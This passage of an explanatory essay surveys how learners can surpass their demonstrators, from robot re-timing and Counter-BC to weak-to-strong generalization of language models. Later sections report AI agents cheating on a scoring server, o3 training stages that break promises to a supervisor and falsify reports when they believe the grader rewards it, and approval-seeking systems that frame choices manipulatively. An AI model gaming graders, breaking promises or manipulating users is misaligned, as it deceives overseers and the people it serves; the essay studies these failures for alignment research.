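However, beating demonstrators on the listed costs did not always mean doing the task well. One version of the method, which learned its own costs for the spacecraft task, satisfied demonstrations 2.24 times as often as a random demonstration did but earned an average return of −269. With demonstrations from human players, whose landings earned 173 on average, one version earned 193 and the other four earned between −487 and 6. The comparison methods all had negative averages.

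This approach could preserve some of the care that a progress reward may remove. If the list includes both time and closeness to a row of glasses, the learner can't satisfy a careful demonstrator by passing the glasses faster but at closer range.

### Adjusting the recorded actions

Most of these methods require practice in a simulator or on a robot, although Shah and colleagues also offer a version of theirs that learns from the recordings and the list of costs alone. Counter-BC, the method that Sagheb and Losey developed to learn what a person meant, needs neither practice nor a list of costs. Around each recorded action *a*, it draws a region C of radius Δ and minimizes

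loss = −Σ q(a′ | s) × log π(a′ | s)

where the sum covers the possible actions a′ in each region. The policy π gives the probability of each action, and q is the same set of probabilities rescaled to add up to 1 within the region.

Suppose a region contains three actions. If the policy gives each a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61. If it gives one 0.9 and the others 0.03 each, the loss falls to 0.32, whichever of the three the person showed. The policy can therefore commit to a nearby action that fits better with what the person did in similar situations. The method is ordinary behavior cloning when the radius is 0, but with an unlimited radius any confident policy has a low loss, whether or not it does the task. Sagheb and Losey's theory shows that a larger radius leads to simpler policies, but it doesn't show that the simpler policy is the one the person intended.

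In the air hockey study, 20 people each steered a robot arm for two minutes, and the researchers trained policies on between 10 and 160 seconds of the combined data. Over 50 rounds of training, Counter-BC's policies hit the puck more often than those of three other cloning methods (p < 0.001) and took less time per hit. In a simulated test, too large a radius made Counter-BC worse than ordinary cloning. Counter-BC also tends to learn only one way of doing a task, such as always passing an obstacle on the right. Nothing in the loss favors faster actions, so a robot that learns from consistently slow demonstrations will probably stay slow.

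### Running a policy faster than its demonstrations

Robot operators usually work well below the robots' limits. *Faster Imitation by Re-timing Demonstrations Within the Controller Limit* (Li, Liu and Zhao, 2026) reports that people in simulated manipulation tasks used only a third to two thirds of the movement the controller allowed at each step. They moved about as fast far from an object as near it, so most of the slowness did not come from taking care at difficult moments.

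Executing a policy's commands at a higher rate makes the arm fall further behind them and enter states absent from the policy's training data. Many policies also plan their actions in short chunks, which may not join up smoothly. On a two-armed robot, *Flash ALOHA* (2026) found that doubling the controller's frequency made the jumps between chunks 3 to 3.5 times as large, while skipping every other action made them 1.5 to 2 times as large.

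*SAIL* (Ranawaka Arachchige, Chen and colleagues, 2025) changes both the policy and the controller to deal with these problems. The policy predicts the poses the robot reached during the demonstrations, not the poses the operator commanded, because the gap between the two changes with speed. A stiffer controller then follows the predicted poses closely. The system keeps each new chunk of actions consistent with the previous one unless the arm has strayed too far from its plan. It also limits the speed so that the robot doesn't run out of commands while it waits for the next chunk. If planning takes 0.2 seconds and a chunk provides ten usable actions, each action has to last more than 0.02 seconds. Across 12 tasks, the robots ran at most 4 times as fast as the demonstrations in simulation and at most 3.2 times as fast in the real world.

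SAIL speeds up only parts of a task, and slows down where the demonstrated path has a complicated shape and where the gripper is about to open or close. Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *DemoSpeedup*, take low variation in a trained policy's actions as a sign that the task needs precision, and speed up the other parts more. Their policies ran up to three times as fast, and some succeeded more often than policies trained at normal speed, which the researchers attribute to the policies having fewer decisions to make. *EgoSpeedUp* (2026) sets the pace of each phase from videos of people doing the task quickly by hand.

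Li and colleagues argue that policies often fail at high speeds simply because they learn from sped-up demonstrations containing movements that the robot can't make. In their simulations, the controller could move the gripper at most 5 centimeters along each axis per step. Two 2-centimeter commands can be merged into one step, but merging two 3-centimeter commands requires a 6-centimeter movement, which exceeds the limit. When they doubled the speed of demonstrations for moving a can, 60 percent of the merged commands exceeded the limit, and success fell from 92 to 60 percent. At triple speed, 72 percent exceeded it and success fell to 1 percent.

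Their rule merges commands only while the total stays within the limit. The table shows success rates and the average number of steps in successful attempts. In the last column, each merge combines at most two commands.

| Task | Original speed | All 1.5× faster | All 2× faster | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a can | 92%, 110 steps | 87%, 91 steps | 60%, 83 steps | 96%, 92 steps |
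| Fitting a square nut | 62%, 168 steps | 72%, 131 steps | 64%, 110 steps | 76%, 115 steps |
| Hanging a tool | 16%, 536 steps | 8%, 450 steps | 0% | 24%, 339 steps |

The rule's speed-up is smaller than the headline figures for the other methods, but it did not reduce success in these tests. Merging more commands sometimes caused failures. With up to four commands per merge, the success rate of another type of policy fell from 85 to 70 percent on the nut task. Staying within the command limit is not always enough either. On an arm with a controller twice as stiff, the rule lowered success by 24 percentage points until the researchers halved the limit they assumed. This matters for systems like SAIL that use stiff controllers.

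Li and colleagues also tested the idea behind DemoSpeedup and found that speeding up the most variable parts of the demonstrations worked badly. People already moved fast in those parts, which left little room to speed them up. Li and colleagues used their own version of the method and trained it only once per task, so their finding does not overturn DemoSpeedup's results, but it suggests that the best parts to speed up depend on the controller.

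A human pace can also be too fast for the robot. *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* (2026) follows the human pace and slows down only where the robot's speed, acceleration or motor limits require it. Moving faster also changes the forces when the robot touches something, so *Does Imitation Learning Preserve Temporal Robustness in Dexterous Manipulation?* (2026) argues for testing the expert and the learner over the same range of speeds.

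Re-timing mostly keeps the demonstrated route. On the grid, merging commands within a limit of one square per axis would shorten the 18-step path only to 17 steps, because the path has a single corner to cut. If the demonstrator had alternated between steps right and steps down, the same rule would merge each pair into a diagonal, leaving nine steps. Merging can therefore remove a joystick's one-axis restriction when the person switches axes often.

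The rule may also remove deliberate care, since it speeds up a robot most where the demonstrator moved slowest. If a person carries a tray slowly past some glasses, the rule would make the robot move much faster there. SAIL might also speed the robot up, because the path is simple and the gripper stays closed. Using the pace of people working by hand is safer here, provided that they also slow down beside the glasses.

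### Practice after imitation

A robot that needs to do a task differently from the demonstrator usually has to try other ways, and it needs a reward to judge each attempt. The reward can come from a progress model such as ReWiND or Robometer, which greatly raised success rates on real robot arms within about an hour of practice.

Practice has not always made robots much faster. Ranawaka Arachchige and colleagues describe earlier systems that practised with rewards designed for the task and became only 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast, while succeeding less often. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the consequences of a failure. Suppose a robot makes 60 attempts an hour and succeeds in 80 percent of them, or 48. If practice makes it 1.3 times as fast but lowers its success rate to 70 percent, it succeeds about 55 times an hour. But if the robot has to wait a minute after each failure while someone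 clears up, it succeeds about 40 times an hour before practice and 39 after.

Practice can produce strategies that nobody demonstrated. In Q\*bert, the T-REX learner learned to score repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge of the board. The learned reward was a poor guide to the true score in that game, so this success was partly luck. In Pong, a similarly poor reward led T-REX to prefer long games without a clear winner. More practice makes the learner better at earning such a reward but doesn't correct the reward itself.

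The next table compares what each route needs and which of the demonstrator's limits it can remove.

| Route | Needed besides demonstrations | Random errors | Slowness | Missing strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rankings by people | Rankings and practice | Yes | If faster runs rank higher | Sometimes |
| Rankings from noise | Practice | Yes | If noise also slows the robot | Less likely |
| Focused satisficing | A list of costs and usually practice | Yes | If time is a cost | Sometimes |
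| Counter-BC | A suitable radius | Yes | No | No |
| Re-timing | The controller's limits | Sometimes | Yes | Rarely |
| Practice with a task reward | The reward, resets and many attempts | Yes | If the reward favors speed | If the robot finds one |

Re-timing can reduce errors as well as slowness. When Li and colleagues used demonstrations from people of mixed skill, merging up to four commands at a time raised success on the can task from 55 to 80 percent. An engineer could therefore re-time the recordings before practice begins, so that the robot spends its limited practice time looking for a better strategy instead of learning to move faster than the operator did.

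## AI systems trained by people weaker than they are

Most of the demonstrators described so far were limited by a joint, a joystick or a shaky hand. People who train a language model rarely face such limits, because they can type any answer they can think of, but they are limited by what they know and how well they judge. A programmer's example solution may run more slowly than one the model would have written, just as a person using a joystick moves a robot arm more slowly than it could go.

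In some kinds of work, AI systems are now usually trained by people weaker than they are. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR reported in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that public models usually match or beat the skilled people tested on coding and optimization tasks. METR rates models by the length of the tasks they can do. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, the best public models complete about half of those that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that these times are for someone new to the project, so a person who already knew the code would need less.

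Models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, but they remain weaker there. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A person who is worse than a model at writing fast programs may therefore still be better at deciding which programs are worth writing.

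### A vote among weak players

A model trained only to imitate people can outperform them if they make different mistakes. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on written records of games from the chess website Lichess. The models learned to predict how each record continued. The training text included the moves and the result, but not the board, the rules or the players' ratings. For each model, the researchers left out all games by players rated above a set limit of 1,000, 1,300 or 1,500.

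A model of this kind gives every possible move a probability, and a setting called the temperature controls how it chooses a move. At a temperature of 1, it picks each move with that probability. Near 0, it almost always picks the most probable move. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 played at a level of about 1,500. The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass those players.

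Zhang and colleagues proved that, in their setting, an imitator can outperform its best teacher only if the temperature is lowered. Their setting assumes that every teacher is equally likely to supply the move in any position, so a perfect imitator at a temperature of 1 plays like a teacher picked at random for each move. If three teachers' moves are worth 2, 4 and 6 points on average, the imitator's are worth 4, less than the best teacher's 6. At a low temperature, the imitator instead plays the move that the teachers as a group choose most often.

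Suppose that in most positions each player finds the best move 40 percent of the time and otherwise picks evenly among six bad moves. In a few positions there is a tempting trap, which each player falls into 70 percent of the time.

| How often each picks the best move | Scattered mistakes | Shared mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Each player | 40% | 30% |
| Model at a temperature of 1 | 40% | 30% |
| Model at a temperature near 0 | 100% | 0% |

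If nine positions in ten are of the first kind, each player finds the best move 39 percent of the time and the low-temperature model finds it 90 percent of the time. But in the remaining positions, the model always falls into the trap, which each player sometimes avoids. A restriction that all the demonstrators share, such as a joystick that can't move diagonally, is a more extreme case, because none of them can make the better move.

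The chess results fit this account. Lowering the temperature raised the share of moves that matched the first choice of Stockfish, a strong chess program, from 23 to 30 percent. It raised the estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points on average but by more than 5 in some positions, as would be expected if it mainly removed occasional blunders. Moves in common positions also varied less in the dataset of players rated up to 1,500 than in the other two. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is why the third model failed to improve on its teachers, though three datasets are too few to establish this. They also say that removing errors this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert could not.

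### A strong student with a weak teacher

A strong model can also outdo a single weak teacher if it already knows much of the answer from its earlier training. At OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this with a small model in place of the human teacher. They trained the small model on correct answers to a task, then had it label new examples. They trained a larger model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included. Finally, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers to see how well it could do. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

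PGR = (student − teacher) / (best the larger model can do − teacher)

If the teacher is right 60 percent of the time, the student 72 percent and the larger model at its best 90 percent, the PGR is 12/30, or 40 percent.

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and training the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as training the smallest. Students beat their teachers in nearly every combination, but the margin varied widely.

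| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | Effect of a larger student | Most helpful change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Over 20%, often over 50% for the largest students | Recovers more | Confidence loss |
| Chess puzzles | From almost 0 to over 40% | Recovers less | Training in steps |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10%, rarely over 20% | Little change | Extra training on unlabeled text |

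When training is done in steps, the small model teaches a slightly larger one, which teaches a larger one still. This helped with chess, where students learned well only from teachers not much weaker than themselves. Results were worst on the preference task, which is the closest of the three to how companies train chatbots.

The confidence loss adds a term to the training objective that strengthens whichever answer the student already rates most likely, so the student can keep an answer that contradicts its teacher's label. If the student gives "yes" a probability of 80 percent and the teacher's label is "no", ordinary training pushes "yes" toward 0. If the student's own answer instead counts for three quarters of the objective and the label for one quarter, the loss is lowest when "yes" has a probability of 75 percent, so "yes" remains the student's answer. With the smallest teacher and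 the largest student, the confidence loss raised the typical gap recovered on the language benchmarks from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent, but it made smaller students slightly worse. The added term strengthens the student's answer whether it is right or wrong, so it helps only when the student's own answers are better than the labels.

### Which mistakes the student copies

A student that perfectly fitted an unlimited supply of its teacher's labels would copy all the teacher's mistakes, and its PGR would be 0. Burns and colleagues trained their students only briefly, but when the teacher was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points on the language benchmarks, but finding the peak requires correct answers.

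Students also agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right. If a teacher is right on 70 percent of questions and the student agrees with it on 80 percent, the student must repeat at least a third of the teacher's mistakes. Larger students repeated fewer of them, perhaps because a small model's mistakes are hard for a large one to learn.

Later theory explains part of this. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's error that depend on how accurate the teacher is and how well its confidence matches its accuracy. It also proves that, under certain assumptions, when the task is to predict numbers, the student's error is lower than the teacher's by at least the amount they disagree.

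Anyone can measure how much a student disagrees with its teacher without knowing the correct answers, but whether that disagreement shows an improvement over the teacher depends on the assumptions. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) construct two worlds that differ only in the truth. The teacher gives the same labels in both, and the student learns the same thing from them, so the two disagree by the same amount. The student's squared error is 3 lower than the teacher's in one world and 1 higher in the other. The student's model is too simple to fully represent the truth in either world.

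In Li and Cai's theory, a student copies the part of a teacher's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. For example, a teacher who grades essays might favor long ones and also react to handwriting. A student that sees only typed text can learn the preference for length but not the reaction to handwriting. Li and Cai give an example in which the teachers' average squared error is 5 in both cases, but the student's is 6 if it can represent the larger part of the error and 3 if it can represent only the smaller part. The most accurate teacher is therefore not always the best one to learn from.

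Comparing several teachers does not expose a mistake they all make. If three teachers score an answer 6, 7 and 8 and it deserves a 7, their errors are −1, 0 and 1. If it deserves a 4, their errors are 2, 3 and 4. The teachers disagree by the same amounts either way, so their scores alone cannot distinguish the two cases. Some correct labels can, and Li and Cai prove that the number needed to choose among teachers depends on how many independent comparisons there are between them, not on how complex the student is. However, the theory covers students whose output is a linear function of their training labels, which excludes a language model that adjusts all its parameters.

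Anthropic has since used AI agents to look for better training methods. In *Automated Alignment Researchers*, the teacher had half a billion parameters and the student had four billion. Two people spent seven days improving four existing methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days and a combined 800 hours of work, which cost about $18,000.

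A server scored the agents' attempts, an advantage that a real overseer of superhuman systems would lack. Anthropic's full account reports that the agents also found ways to cheat that the researchers had not foreseen, and concludes that designing good tests is now the main bottleneck. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* adds that the gains disappeared in production. The result shows that agents can close a large gap on one dataset when somebody has the answers, but it provides little evidence about what happens when nobody has them.

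### What people can do and what they can judge

People can often judge work that they could not do themselves. Someone who always tilts the coffee cup when moving it with a joystick can still recognize a level one, and someone who cannot write a fast sorting program can time two of them to see which is faster. A model trained on such judgments is not limited to what its teachers can demonstrate, which is why companies ask people to compare answers as well as write them.

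But human judgment has limits too. Burns and colleagues imagine a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. No person could reliably tell whether that code is safe to run or follows the user's intentions. Automatic checks may be faster than human judgment but cover less. In March 2026, METR reported on code changes by recent AI agents that had passed the tests in a benchmark built from real software projects. The projects' maintainers would have rejected roughly half of these changes.

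Replacing demonstrations with judgments also introduces a new kind of error. Suppose reviewers approve 90 percent of a model's sound answers and 95 percent of its flawed but persuasive ones. Reinforcement learning that rewards approval will train the model to favor the flawed answers, whereas a model trained to imitate the reviewers' own answers would be unlikely to learn to write flawed but persuasive ones if the reviewers never do. A more capable model will be better at finding answers that reviewers wrongly approve.

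### Pursuing the judgment instead of the intention

A grader is whatever scores a model's output in training, such as a program that runs tests. A model that tries to do what its developers intend behaves the same as one that tries to get a high score from the grader, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) told the two apart by changing what the models believed about the grader and checking whether their behavior changed.

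The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, made two copies of a model. They trained one on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another, and trained the other on documents with the preferences swapped. The styles were neutral, such as single or double quotation marks. If the first copy uses single quotes 80 percent of the time and the second 30 percent, the 50-point gap measures how strongly the model favors the grader's preference over the users'. The documents had to describe both preferences because a model that learned only the grader's might infer that users share it, and adopt the style to please them.

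To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method generally identified the right party, except with the version trained to please users, which slightly favored the grader on three of four tests. The researchers attribute this more to that version's training than to the measurement.

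They then applied the method to four stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later stages sided more with the grader against users, leadership or European law. This increase was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two of the other parties against each other, so a general increase in responsiveness to learned documents does not fully explain the result.

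Another experiment tested honesty by having the model promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then complete a coding task that required that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise at each stage.

| Training stage | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

According to the documents, OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite in both cases. When the model believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it was more honest at the late stage than at the early one. Someone who tested it only in that condition would have concluded that training had made it more trustworthy. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed a similar pattern.

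These were unfinished versions of a model with deliberately implanted beliefs, so the percentages do not describe a released product. They are still good evidence that a learner can come to follow the judgment of its work instead of the intention behind it, and that this tendency can grow with training. Training a different model to cheat on tests had a similar effect, raising its average gap in favor of the grader from 33 to 86 points.

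When a learner is more capable than its teachers, its goal matters more than the mistakes it copies from them. A learner that aims to do what its teachers meant can use its greater ability to correct their errors, but one that seeks their approval has a reason to leave those errors alone or exploit them.

### Where the robot comparison holds

An engineer can calculate a robot arm's reach from its joint limits, or measure it by having the arm try. There is no comparable test for a language model, because it can reproduce any text a person writes. A feasibility filter would therefore not remove any written demonstrations.

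Yet the model can still face something like infeasibility. Suppose a doctor examines a patient and writes a diagnosis, and a model learns from the patient's written questions and the doctor's replies. The model can copy the words but cannot perform the examination, so it may learn to state findings it has no way of making. It then stays near the demonstration but fails at the task, like the bookshelf arm that follows a route around the books as closely as it can, and a score that compared only the words would not reveal the failure.

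Robot tasks also tend to have checkable goals, such as lifting a cube off a table. Methods that reward progress toward the goal and let the learner find its own way should carry over best to other tasks with checkable goals, such as making a program pass its tests or run faster. Reinforcement learning has produced its clearest gains in coding and mathematics for this reason. Advice to a friend, a research plan or a new law has no final state that a camera or a test can detect, and people may disagree about whether it succeeded.

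In other respects, the language model has an easier problem than the robot. Its teachers can explain what they meant, and it can ask them questions. It has also read a great deal about how people get tired, rush, forget and miscalculate, which should help it estimate their limits better than a robot can from three joystick recordings. But Burns and colleagues warn that this knowledge could also make human mistakes easier to copy. Their student models may have had trouble imitating a small model's peculiar errors, whereas a future model will probably be very good at predicting what a person would say. Their student models had also read text by capable people beforehand, so the right answers were already familiar to them, and knowledge that no human has written down may be harder to draw out.

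### Explaining preferences away

A system that allows for people's limits could also mistake their preferences for errors. Suppose a woman asks an AI system to manage her savings. The system calculates that she would be much better off financially if she sold her house and moved, but she refuses. She may not have understood the figures, or she may want to live near her sister. As with the person who always took the ramp, both explanations fit the behavior, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that the system could not tell which is right by watching her for longer without further assumptions.

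The confidence loss shows on a small scale how such a system might go wrong. It worked on the language benchmarks because those questions have correct answers that do not depend on the teacher's labels. But when the question is what the woman wants, the correct answer depends largely on what she says. The loss treats a label she got wrong the same as a preference the model did not expect.

The best reply to this worry is that taking people's choices at face value can also override their preferences, as when a robot concludes from the spilled coffee that the person wanted to spill it. A system also doesn't have to act on its guess about someone's limits. It can explain the figures to the woman, show her both plans and let her choose.

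If a person refuses an AI system's proposal only because she misunderstood it, she should choose differently once she understands. Suppose the system thinks misunderstanding and disagreement are equally likely reasons for her refusal. Once the proposal has been clearly explained, it expects her to accept with 90 percent probability if she had only misunderstood, and to refuse for certain if she disagreed. If she still refuses, the probability that she had only misunderstood falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 1), or about 9 percent. If the system instead becomes more confident that she is confused, it is treating either choice as evidence of misunderstanding, so neither could refute its explanation.

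The test depends on her ability to judge what she hears, and she is least likely to have it where the system is furthest ahead of her. The system also chooses which plans to show her and how to describe them, and a system that seeks approval could describe them in whatever way gets her to agree. Someone else should check the description. If nobody can, her refusal should stand, because she can still sell the house next year but may not be able to buy it back if she sells it now.
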